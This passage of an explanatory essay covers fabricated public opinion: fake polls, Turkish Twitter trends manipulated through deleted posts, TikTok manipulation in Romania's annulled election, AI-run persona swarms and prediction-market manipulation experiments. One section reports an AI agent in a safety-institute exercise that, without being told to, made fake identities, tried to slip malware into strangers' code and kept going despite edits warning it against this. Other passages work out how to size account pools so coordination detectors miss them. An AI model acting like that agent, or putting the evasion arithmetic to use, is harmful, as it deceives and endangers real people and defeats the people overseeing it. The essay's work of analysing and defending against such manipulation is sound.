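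More pollsters may also have to identify themselves in public. Clement found that firms whose websites named no staff, including Wedgewood, accounted for 14 per cent of the polls on the Times' trackers for national support for Congress and competitive Senate races. One of these firms, Quantus Insights, has since added names and photographs, while another, SoCal Strategies, disappeared from the internet on 22 October while FiftyPlusOne was investigating it. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *More pollster funny business uncovered by FiftyPlusOne*, say that FiftyPlusOne will take no more of SoCal's polls and will remove two whose authenticity is in dispute, but will keep the others. Wedgewood had been willing to give names in private, but the main benefit of publishing names is that colleagues can object if someone misuses them.

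Fabricated polls will probably be harder to detect from raw data next time, because fabricators now know which columns exposed Wedgewood. They can buy a small genuine survey for $900 or less and copy its format. Poll trackers would be harder to fool if they asked the panel company whether it had conducted the interviews under those transaction numbers.

Asking the panel company for its original file could also expose a pollster who interviews real people and then changes their answers. Strength In Numbers reports that the polling firm The Public Sentiment Institute admitted in August to switching some respondents from one candidate to another, whose campaign had paid the firm about $1,500. Every respondent number in such a poll could be genuine, so the test that caught Wedgewood would not detect the changes.

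## Manufactured trends on Twitter in Turkey and TikTok in Romania

FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood by asking for the data behind its polls. A trending list is harder to check, because the platform compiles it automatically and doesn't publish the formula. On Turkish Twitter, the posts behind a fake trend had usually disappeared before the trend reached the list.

### What a trending list measures

A trending list ranks topics by how sharply posting about them has risen, not by how many people care about them. If it went by the total number of posts, a few perennial subjects such as football would probably lead it every day. A simple score of this kind is

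score = (posts now − usual posts) / √(usual posts).

Dividing by the square root allows for the larger chance fluctuations in busy topics. Suppose people mention a football club 2,500 times in an ordinary five minutes, and a new slogan once. An extra 400 posts in five minutes would give the club a score of 400 / 50 = 8, but the slogan a score of 400 / 1 = 400. If the same 400 posts were spread evenly over a day, the slogan would score only about 1.4 in each five-minute period.

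Twitter kept its actual formula secret, and it was surely more complicated, but any measure of sudden growth favours a short, coordinated burst of posts. Unlike a seller's fake reviews, posts promoting a brand-new slogan have no honest ones to outweigh.

### Posts that vanished within minutes

Twitter refreshed its list of trends every five minutes but didn't check whether the posts it had counted still existed. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) documented how people exploited this weakness in Turkey from 2015 onwards. The researchers later extended the study to early 2021. In a typical attack, hundreds of accounts posted the phrase they wanted to trend within a few minutes, padded with random dictionary words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". They then deleted the posts, mostly within ten minutes. In 71 per cent of the cases with precise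 timings, the attackers had deleted every post before the phrase reached the list.

Deleting the posts cleared the trend's page, so the customer's own posts could come first when someone clicked on the trend. Many of the accounts belonged to real people, and deletion also hid the activity from them. Researchers examined 1,031 accounts and found ordinary human conversations on 486, most of which they suspect attackers had hijacked. They reached 13 of the owners and confirmed that someone else had partial control of their accounts. Some owners knew but didn't think the problem was big enough to fix.

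The nonsense text made the attacks easy to recognise. The researchers worked from an archive of 1 per cent of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. After labelling several thousand trends by hand, they built a simple classifier. It flagged a trend if the archive held at least four deleted nonsense tweets containing the phrase, and if more than 45 per cent of the nonsense tweets containing it had been deleted. Four tweets in the archive correspond to about 400 on Twitter, or one for every 30,000 active users in Turkey. In testing, the classifier raised no false alarms and missed about 1 per cent of attacks.

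It found 19,485 fake phrases between June 2015 and September 2019, and about 108,000 accounts that had taken part. These are minimum figures, since the classifier could recognise only this one method. The fake trends also did better than real ones:

| | Fake trends | Other trends |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time between the posts and the trend | About 5 minutes | 63 minutes |
| First position on the list | Mostly in the top five | Spread evenly over the top 50 |
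| Median time on the list | 105 minutes | 60 minutes, for those in the top ten |

In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47.5 per cent of Turkey's top five Twitter trends on an average day and 27 per cent of its top ten. Their share of the top five peaked at 68 per cent four days before Istanbul reran its mayoral election. They also made up about a fifth of the worldwide top ten.

Fake trends appear to have been cheap. Elmas and colleagues cite a 2020 BBC report that a fake trend cost about £150 in one country, and a 2013 report that Twitter charged companies $200,000 to promote a trend officially.

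The researchers reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019, and the company acknowledged they were real. After a second report in June 2020, Twitter said it would forward the details to the relevant team. By July 2020 it had suspended about a quarter of the accounts, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

A later study, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), used the same posting patterns to label the bots in bulk. Both studies came out before Twitter became X in July 2023, so they don't show whether X still counts deleted posts or how many of its trends are fake today. Outsiders would need data on deletions to repeat the work. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and its decision would require X to give researchers access to data, according to *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II*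 (2026), a House Judiciary Committee report by Republican staff who oppose the fine.

### Who believed the Turkish trends

About a third of the 6,566 fake phrases from 2019 advertised betting sites and other illicit businesses, which only needed people to click and had no interest in changing beliefs about public opinion. Another 19 per cent appealed to the government, often for jobs, and 12 per cent concerned party politics. It mattered to the customers behind these appeals and political phrases that the demand seemed to come from the public.

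Some journalists and academics did believe that. In September 2018, an attack put the slogan "Syrians Get Out" on the trends list. Several academic works later wrongly attributed the slogan to the public, and one said it arose from fear of a new wave of migration. Turkish media likewise mistook "Because They Stole", a slogan accusing the opposition of stealing votes in Istanbul, for a grassroots campaign.

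It is much less clear whether the slogans changed anyone's mind about Syrians or the election. Much of the attention to "Syrians Get Out" was negative. Ekrem İmamoğlu, the candidate accused in "Because They Stole", won the rerun, though he might have won by more without the slogan. Elmas and colleagues couldn't measure the effect on the public, partly because likes and retweets can be manipulated too.

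Fake trends could also become partly true, like the inverted song charts in the Music Lab. Once a phrase was on the trending list, real users argued about it and left their posts up. Someone who looked at the hashtag a day later would have found a real controversy and little sign of how it began.

### Romania's annulled election

The Romanian case had far greater consequences, but the public evidence is weaker. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The country's intelligence services alleged that Russia had covertly supported him through a coordinated campaign on TikTok. According to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), intelligence documents described 25,000 TikTok bot accounts that suddenly became active a few weeks before the vote.

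The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December. The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to suspend that decision. Nicușor Dan, a liberal mayor, won the rescheduled election in May 2025.

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, identifies three methods in the preliminary evidence. A network of accounts used fake engagement to trigger TikTok's search recommendations. Influencers took part in at least one campaign without disclosing it. People also used livestream gifts, bought with virtual coins, to amplify political content. Only the fake engagement is indirect belief manipulation, because influencers and livestreamers address their viewers directly.

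Unlike a trending list, TikTok's "For You" feed is personalised and doesn't show which videos are popular nationally. Fake engagement might still influence what people see there, and it inflates the like and follower counts that they may take as signs of support.

### What TikTok found

At first, a TikTok representative said the company had found no evidence of a covert operation in recent weeks (Romania Insider, *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*). But between 6 December and 7 January, TikTok (2024) disclosed several networks, two of which it had disrupted in late November.

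| Candidate or party promoted | Operated from | Accounts | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | Romania | 78 | 1,781 |
| Mircea Geoană, an independent | Romania | 12 | 1,704 |
| Nicolae Ciucă and the National Liberal Party (PNL) | Romania | 21 | 123 |
| The Social Democratic Party | Moldova | 68 | 2 |
| The AUR party and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu | Turkey | 4,453 at first, later 27,217 | 8,841 at first |

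The accounts in the largest network had about three followers each and posted comments, not videos. Someone had paid a commercial supplier of fake engagement to post the comments, but TikTok didn't know who.

On 7 December 2024, TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a 25,000-account network associated with Georgescu's campaign. The House Judiciary Committee quotes this statement as a reason to doubt the intelligence services. But a month later, TikTok had banned about 27,000 accounts in a single network. That network mainly promoted AUR, and TikTok didn't say whether it was the one in the intelligence documents, so the similar totals may be a coincidence.

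TikTok also reported blocking nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania between September and early December, and removing another seven million. These figures cover the whole platform, so they don't show how many likes were for Georgescu.

### Who paid

The intelligence services pointed to Russia, but the House Judiciary Committee cites press reports from late December 2024 that another Romanian party had funded the campaign. The reports were based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, and the headline of the article the committee cites names the Liberals.

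These accounts may partly concern different activities. The influencer campaign that *The Great Data Standoff* mentions promoted an ideal candidate without naming anyone. A party could have paid for such a campaign, only for viewers to associate the message with a rival. This might explain the payments to influencers, but not who bought the comments from fake accounts. One part of the campaign could also have had a Romanian sponsor and another a foreign one.

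### The investigation under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission is investigating whether TikTok met its duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to assess and reduce systemic risks to elections. The Commission is not judging who should have won, and a platform could presumably breach that duty even if the manipulation changed no votes.

On 5 December 2024, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data related to election risks, as European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts* reports. It opened formal proceedings on 17 December. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the proceedings concern TikTok's policies on political advertising and the risk that coordinated or automated accounts could manipulate its recommendations.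 The maximum fine is 6 per cent of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover.

The case was still open in October 2026. According to Income Magazine's *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Romanian journalists that the Commission was requesting a lot of evidence from TikTok and that other European elections now contributed to the inquiry.

In November 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's For You feed in a separate case. EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’* explains that the case opened in February 2024 and concerns how the feed keeps serving more of the same sensitive material. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). By then the Commission had not fined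 TikTok in any DSA case.

The US House Judiciary Committee accuses the European Commission of using the Digital Services Act (DSA) against conservative and populist parties. The Commission has repeatedly said that the DSA safeguards freedom of expression, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*.

### Views and votes

BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) reports that Georgescu's content received more than 100 million views in two months, or roughly 12 for each of TikTok's about 8.1 million users in Romania. But some people must have watched far more than others, and the total doesn't separate views that fake engagement produced from views the videos would have had anyway. The total doesn't show that the views caused Georgescu's votes either, since a candidate who is gaining real support will also attract viewers.

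To estimate the effect on votes, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar voters who saw different amounts of the artificially boosted content. TikTok's counts of banned accounts don't allow this comparison. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect, but it may be a poor guide to a campaign with 100 million views because its posts mostly reached a small group of users.

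### The role of AI

The Turkish attackers did not use generative AI. Elmas and colleagues noted that text generators of the time were costly to use and couldn't write short, relevant posts about a phrase missing from their training data. Language models can now write such posts cheaply and run the accounts, and a classifier that looks for strings of random words would miss these posts.

In Romania, TikTok described invented personas and a paid supplier but didn't say whether either used AI. But its own recommendation algorithm played a part by selecting which videos to show each user.

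### Making trends harder to fake

Counting each account only once would have done little to stop the attacks in Turkey, because each account already posted a phrase just once per attack. Requiring established accounts wouldn't have stopped them either, because many of the hijacked accounts had real histories. In one group of about 2,000, most were created between 2012 and 2014. A minimum number of followers might have excluded much of the comment network in Romania, but it would also exclude ordinary people who have just joined. Platforms could instead look for accounts that repeatedly appear together behind unrelated trends, much as Amazon seems to look for reviewers who repeatedly appear together under unrelated products.

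Ignoring deleted posts when calculating trends is simple and would have stopped most of the Turkish attacks as the attackers ran them. Elmas and colleagues also suggest heavily penalising a phrase for each deletion. That seems riskier, because opponents could keep a genuine hashtag off the list by posting it and then deleting their posts. Attackers could get around the simpler rule by leaving their posts up, but the owners of hijacked accounts would then be more likely to notice them. AI-written text doesn't prevent this, since even a well-written post looks odd to an owner who didn't write it.

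Human reviewers can recognise campaigns that no fixed rule anticipates, but they need time. A typical fake trend in Turkey stayed on the list for 105 minutes, so a reviewer who removed it after half an hour would cut its time there by about 70 per cent. Reviewers also need to know the language and the local politics. TikTok had 95 Romanian-speaking moderators in December 2024, or one for every 85,000 users. For the rerun it added more Romanian-language experts and improved its labelling of political accounts, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok established task force on presidential elections in Romania, EU Commissioner said* (2025). Letting staff remove political trends also invites accusations of bias, especially if the platform doesn't publish its reasons.

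A platform can also drop its trending list, as critics urged Twitter to do before the 2020 US election under the hashtag #UntrendOctober. This would remove the trending spots that Turkish attackers were selling, but it would also take away a way for genuine campaigns to reach people who don't already follow them. On TikTok, removing a public list would leave in place the personalised feed and the fake likes and comments on individual videos.

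## Networks of AI-run accounts

The accounts behind Turkey's fake trends posted a phrase padded with random words and deleted it minutes later. That was enough to reach a trending list, but nobody who read the posts would have mistaken them for public opinion. To pass for a member of the public, an account has to respond convincingly when someone replies to it and have a believable posting history. Until recently, a person had to write those posts and responses, so a campaign could run either many crude accounts or a few convincing ones.

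### From botnets to swarms

A traditional botnet is a set of accounts that follow a script, for instance by posting the same slogan every morning and liking each other's posts. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues use "swarm" for a more flexible network whose agents keep their identities and memories over time, vary their wording while pursuing a common goal, adjust to replies and to the platform, and need little human supervision.

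Suppose a campaign wants a city to believe that its residents oppose a new bus lane. A botnet posts "No bus lane!" 500 times. In a swarm of AI-run accounts, one account might pose as a florist and post about weddings for three months before complaining about how the lane would affect deliveries. If someone asks where the shop is, the model makes up an address and stores it so that it can give the same one a month later. Another account, posing as a keen cyclist, disagrees with the florist at first and gradually comes to agree.

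AI-run accounts can coordinate without anyone scripting their exchanges. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues put agents with a propaganda goal on a simulated social network with other agents playing ordinary users. Some teams knew only the goal, some also knew which other accounts were on their side, and some could discuss strategy and vote on it. The more organised teams amplified each other more and pushed more uniform messages, but telling agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them deliberate. Because the ordinary users were also language models, the experiment didn't test whether people would believe the propaganda.

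### Which parts are forecast

Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms could fabricate consensus because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. A swarm could post the same view in separate communities, in each one's own idiom, and like those posts until left and right appeared to agree. They call these harms conditional, but treat it as established that language models can cheaply write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than human-written ones, and that the models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies. They also point to deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but none of those requires a swarm.

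They also suggest that swarms may run millions of small tests, posting variants of a message and copying whichever does best. This looks like the weakest part of the forecast, because a swarm can write variants for almost nothing but can't create real readers to test them on. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 2,300 readers per version to distinguish a message that 2 per cent of readers like from one that 1 per cent like. A million such tests would need more than 4.5 billion views. Even the 100 million views of Georgescu's content in Romania would have been enough for only about 20,000 tests.

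In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, although the components were advancing quickly. Their paper concentrates on Africa and sorts AI-assisted campaigns into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and rewords messages for human operators | Well documented |
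| Coordinated personas | Gives many accounts distinct identities, under human direction | Documented |
| Adaptive campaigns | Changes messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | Mostly experiments |
| Goal-revising swarms | Also changes its own intermediate aims and reassigns tasks | Speculative |

They expect the first operations to combine people, who supply local knowledge and credible accounts, with models, which supply volume. They cite a state-backed campaign whose operators published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

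The effect of fabricated consensus may depend more on who sees it than on how many people do. In 2025, 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Radio is still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed. But the people online include many of the journalists, officials and teachers who shape national debate. They may mistake the fabricated consensus for public opinion and repeat it on air, where listeners can't see the accounts it came from.

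Small online populations are also easier to fill with fake accounts. A snapshot of Twitter follower networks identified 56,505 accounts as Malian, so 565 fake ones would have equalled 1 per cent of that number. Language provides some protection, since models have less training data in many African languages and are worse at them than at English. But the same shortage of data also weakens automated moderation and detection.

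### What operators have done

The best-known real case falls between the second and third levels. In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), Anthropic described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that used the company's model Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote replies in character and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. A like from a fake account raises the public count even if nobody reads what the account writes.

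The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operators seem to have cared more about keeping the accounts running than about reaching a large audience. The count of real accounts is a weak measure of reach, because it includes accounts whose owners may have ignored the replies. Anthropic's figures don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

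An operation that OpenAI disclosed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) comes closer to fabricating a consensus. Its operators, probably based in China, used ChatGPT to generate comments attacking a Taiwanese video game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. They then generated an article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash. Readers of the article would have seen the backlash reported as fact, without seeing the accounts that fabricated it.

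AI companies' disclosures cover only the customers they catch. An operator can avoid this scrutiny by downloading a model and running it privately. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in character, though these experiments didn't establish what a complete campaign would cost.

Leaks and journalism have revealed other operations. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, profiles political targets and generates content for them. Researchers who reviewed the documents linked the firm to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. Another product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each of a campaign's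 supporters to post from their own accounts. It has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

### Fake support that nobody ordered

In all these operations, a person decided to fake the support. In a July 2026 exercise, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network it had built, and an agent running Mythos 5 faked support without being told to. AISI later reviewed 122 runs of the exercise with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs.

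Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the most serious run was one of those with faulty instructions. After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed that one machine on the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found a project there, owned by strangers, that it thought the machine downloaded, and set out to put malware in it.

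Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what the agent did next. The agent opened an account through the anonymity network Tor, submitted its code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a person. An outside developer ran some of the agent's other code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent responded by using a second identity to email the maintainers and vouch for the change. It was still pressing them when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

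AISI's report also describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. No operator had arranged this, though the agents all had the same task.

AISI and Anthropic then replayed the main run many times, with a language model simulating the internet. In Anthropic's replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, but 13 per cent when Anthropic inserted a remark into the model's earlier reasoning that real people could get hurt. Such edits had little effect once the attack was under way. The model stopped in 2 per cent of the later replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an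 open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's hypothesis of a kind of "momentum", in which the agent infers from its notes and past actions that someone has approved its course.

Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar persistence. They resumed the run just before the agent submitted its code and added up to 16 edits to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16 edits, the agent attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when asked directly, the same model mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person. Asking a model whether it would fake support may therefore be a poor way to find out.

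Later models did much better in a separate set of simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models more often reasoned that they might be being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

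The incident shows that an agent can invent independent-looking endorsements in pursuit of another goal. It is weaker evidence about whether such endorsements persuade people. The agent was trying to convince a few maintainers who could inspect the code, and the outside developer settled the matter by running it. Someone reading 400 approving comments on a tax proposal has no comparable way to check them.

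### Whether fake comments change minds

Fake comments might change readers' own opinions, or only their impression of what others think. Zerback, Toepfl and Knöpfle tested the first possibility in *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation* (2021). They exposed 2,353 people to fabricated pro-Russian comments on three political issues. The comments shifted people's opinions and made them less certain.

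The researchers also tested three kinds of advance warning on some participants. Only the warning that rebutted the specific arguments the comments later made helped, and its effect was short-lived. This suggests that preparing the public for swarms would be difficult, because an operator can have a model produce new arguments in seconds, while each rebuttal has to be written, checked and shown to people before they see the comments.

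In *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (2022), Zerback and Toepfl found that such comments also distort readers' impressions of public opinion, which is the effect a fake consensus relies on. The change in readers' own views is harder to interpret, because a comment contains an argument as well as a sign that somebody agrees with it. A reader might find the argument convincing even if they knew that one person had written all the comments. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to hold the arguments constant and vary only the number of people who seem to hold them, much as the Music Lab changed the download counts but not the songs.

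In an experiment, researchers also show participants the comments, while on a real platform most people may never see them, as happened with the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016. However, swarms might be more persuasive than fixed comments because they can reply. The simulated debates described at the start tested AI personas that reply, but on simulated people.

### Looking for coordination

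Detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts work less well against a large pool of them. Suppose a campaign wants 50 fake likes on each of 100 posts. If it uses the same 50 accounts every time, any two of them will have 100 liked posts in common, which is easy to spot. If it instead draws 50 accounts at random from a pool of *N* for each post, two accounts will share on average about

100 × (50 / *N*)²

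of the posts. The costs below use the average US price of 26 cents to verify an account.

| Accounts in the pool | Fake likes per account | Posts that two accounts share, on average | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | $13 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | $130 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.01 | $1,300 |

Using ten times as many accounts costs ten times as much but reduces the average number of posts that two accounts have both liked to a hundredth. Two genuine supporters of a politician could easily have more liked posts in common than two fake accounts from the pool of 500.

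A pool of 5,000 accounts that do nothing except like one campaign post would look odd. The accounts need to appear to have hobbies, friends and a plausible daily routine. AI makes the biggest difference to detection here, because it can supply cover activity that human operators couldn't keep up. Platforms can still look for traces unrelated to what the accounts post, such as shared devices or sign-ups on the same day.

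Detectors also have to avoid flagging real campaigns. If a trade union asks its members to post on Monday morning about a strike, their accounts will show a sudden burst of similar activity. Schroeder and colleagues warn that operators could train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, and that platforms may wrongly label people as bots. They still favour judging accounts by their behaviour rather than their content, because a platform can then act against fake accounts without ruling on what is true. They aim only to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

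Platforms may not try very hard to stop fake accounts, since these accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms sell to advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want independent audits and published figures for bot traffic, which would also give readers an estimate of how much activity is fake.

### Proof of personhood

A platform could instead require proof of personhood, which means showing that each account belongs to a different human being. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which an issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. When that person joins a website, cryptography lets them prove they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. The site can recognise when the same person tries to join again, but two sites can't link that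 person's accounts.

This would probably work well against agents that fake support on their own initiative, because they have nobody to lend them an identity. When Mythos 5 gave up on an attack in AISI's simulated exercises, its reasoning mainly cited practical barriers, such as failing to open an email or GitHub account. An organised campaign has people who can get past such barriers, but it would need a great many of them. If each person charged $5 to lend a credential, the pool of 5,000 would cost $25,000 instead of $1,300. The campaign could save money by using the same 50 people for every post, but then their overlapping likes would reveal them. The two defences therefore work better together than either alone.

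Schroeder and colleagues call stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious objections:

- Millions of people online have no identity documents.
- Checking faces or irises instead creates sensitive data that someone could misuse.
- Criminals can hijack verified accounts.
- Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if a government can find out who they are.

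Anonymous credentials reduce the danger to dissidents, though people living under a hostile government might reasonably distrust any credentials it issues. Regular re-verification would limit hijacking but cause everyone some inconvenience. Schroeder and colleagues also mention small subscription fees, which need no identity check. At a dollar a month, 5,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a year, but the fee would also put off many of the real people whose opinions the platform is supposed to reflect.

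Rented identities are a harder problem. In the 2018 study, people doing small online jobs sold YouTube accounts for 11 cents each, but they could open a new account for every buyer. Someone with a single credential would give up their only place on the site by selling it, and would presumably charge more. Supporters of a cause, however, may lend theirs for free. Kunst and colleagues call this "cyborg propaganda". A central hub issues an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill, and an AI model turns it into thousands of different messages, each in the style of the supporter who will post it. Every account belongs to a real person, so it would pass a proof-of-personhood check, and the varied wording hides the messages' common source.

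It isn't obvious that a platform should stop this. Kunst and colleagues take seriously the argument that such tools let ordinary people pool their influence, much as a union does, against elites who already have large audiences. If the supporters agree with what they post, a count of them is accurate, but it misleads readers about independence, since 5,000 people who responded to a prompt look like 5,000 who each decided to speak up. Kunst and colleagues would leave individual posters alone and regulate the hubs by classing them as political action committees (American groups that raise and spend money on elections) and requiring them to disclose what they coordinate.

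## Experiments on moving prediction market prices

A trader who pushes a prediction market price in the wrong direction loses money on average, and whoever trades the price back gains that money. Liking a post carries no such penalty, and nobody gets a comparable reward for correcting ratings, polls or trending lists. Many economists have therefore argued that prediction markets resist manipulation. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by placing misleading bets at racetracks, on websites and in laboratories.

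### Why a wrong price should correct itself

Suppose a manipulator bids a contract on a bill's passage up to 60 cents when the best-informed traders think it is worth 50. Anyone who sells to the manipulator at 60 gains ten cents per contract on average, so informed traders keep selling until the price is back near 50.

This only works if some traders know better than the market what the contract is worth, have enough money to outlast the manipulator, and are willing to risk it. They also have to recognise that the manipulator's trade isn't based on private knowledge. That can be hard, because a sudden purchase often does mean that someone has learned something. Traders who see the price jump to 60 may raise their own estimates instead of selling.

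In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) make the stronger claim that manipulation can make prices more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target. The other traders don't know the target, but they correct for the manipulator's average bias, so that bias has no effect on prices. When the target is harder to predict, informed traders can earn more by betting against the manipulator, so more traders find it worthwhile to become informed.

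Suppose researching the bill's true chances costs $50, and a trader who does it can expect to win $30 from ordinary gamblers. Nobody does the research, so the price remains a rough guess. If traders also expect a manipulator to lose $40 to whoever has done the research, the expected winnings rise to $70. The research is then worth doing, and the price may end up closer to the truth than it would have been without the manipulator.

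In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a single purchase can push the price the wrong way if other traders can't tell why someone made it. But knowing that manipulators may be present leads traders to do more research, which should make prices more accurate on average across all the occasions when someone might manipulate. He adds that the theory rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

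*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, models a trader who has a stake in a decision that the market price will guide. If everyone knows about the stake, the trader can often still pass on honest information by making a costly trade that earns the others' trust. That trust breaks down if the others are unsure whether the stake exists and it would be large, a situation closer to covert manipulation.

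### What it costs to move an automated market maker

In a small market, a buyer may wait a long time for a seller. Some platforms solve this with an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of contracts and always quotes a price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the kind used by Manifold, a website where people bet on questions written mostly by users.

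The market maker holds *y* yes shares, which each pay one unit of currency if the event happens, and *n* no shares, which each pay one unit if it doesn't. The price of a yes share is

price = *n* / (*n* + *y*).

One yes share and one no share together always pay exactly one unit. So when a trader spends *x* units, the market maker can turn the money into *x* shares of each kind and add them to its reserves. It then hands over *q* yes shares, just enough to bring the product of the two reserves back to what it was:

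(*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*, which gives *q* = *x*(*n* + *x* + *y*) / (*n* + *x*).

When the market maker holds 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, the price of yes is 50 per cent. A trader who spends 105.5 units on yes raises both reserves to 1,105.5. The market maker then gives the trader 201 yes shares, leaving itself 904.5, to bring the product of the two reserves back to a million. The price is now 1,105.5 / 2,010, or 55 per cent.

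If 50 per cent was right, those 201 shares are worth 100.5 units on average. The trader has put up about 106 units but expects to lose only five. Larger shifts cost much more:

| Price after the trade | Units spent | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if 50% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 106 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 70% | 528 | 873 | 91 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

Doubling the shift from five points to ten roughly quadruples the manipulator's loss, so small distortions are very cheap.

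Traders also have little to gain from correcting a small distortion. A trader who moves the price from 55 back to 50 spends about 95 units on "no" shares and expects to gain five, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. But the trader has a 50 per cent chance of losing all 95 units, and cautious traders won't risk most of their savings on those odds. Rasooly and Rozzi simulate traders who value each extra unit less the richer they are (they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth). One who has 100 units and is sure the true probability is 50 per cent would stake only about eight of them, lowering the price by less than half a point.

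In the basic version of the simulation, 11 such traders with widely differing beliefs undo about 40 per cent of a five-point shock before the price settles. Price reversion, the return of a price towards its earlier level after a manipulative trade, is faster and more complete when there are more traders or when their initial beliefs are closer together.

Traders have less incentive to correct a distorted price if they learn from it. Someone who privately puts the probability at 50 per cent, but gives 60 per cent of the weight to a market price of 55, arrives at an estimate of 53. They see an error of two points instead of five, and their expected profit from correcting it drops from five units to 0.8. If traders adopt the market price as their belief, the price does not revert.

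### Random trades in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi then moved prices on Manifold, which had about 10,000 active users at the time. Users traded in the site's own currency, which they could buy at 100 units to the dollar but could redeem only as donations to charity. Even so, prices were well calibrated. For example, events priced at 40 per cent happened about 40 per cent of the time.

*Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2023) set out the experiment's design in advance. The researchers chose yes-or-no markets with at least ten traders, on subjects such as the US election, the war in Ukraine and progress in AI. They left out any market that would cost more than 200 units ($2) to move by five points. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to a purchase that raised the price by five points, one that lowered it by the same amount,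 or no trade. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

News also moves prices, so it is impossible to tell from a single market how much of a manipulation's effect remains. Over hundreds of markets, the average effect of news should be about the same in each group, so any remaining gap between the groups comes from the trades.

| Time since the trades | Gap between markets pushed up and pushed down | Share of the original gap left |
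|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 100% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

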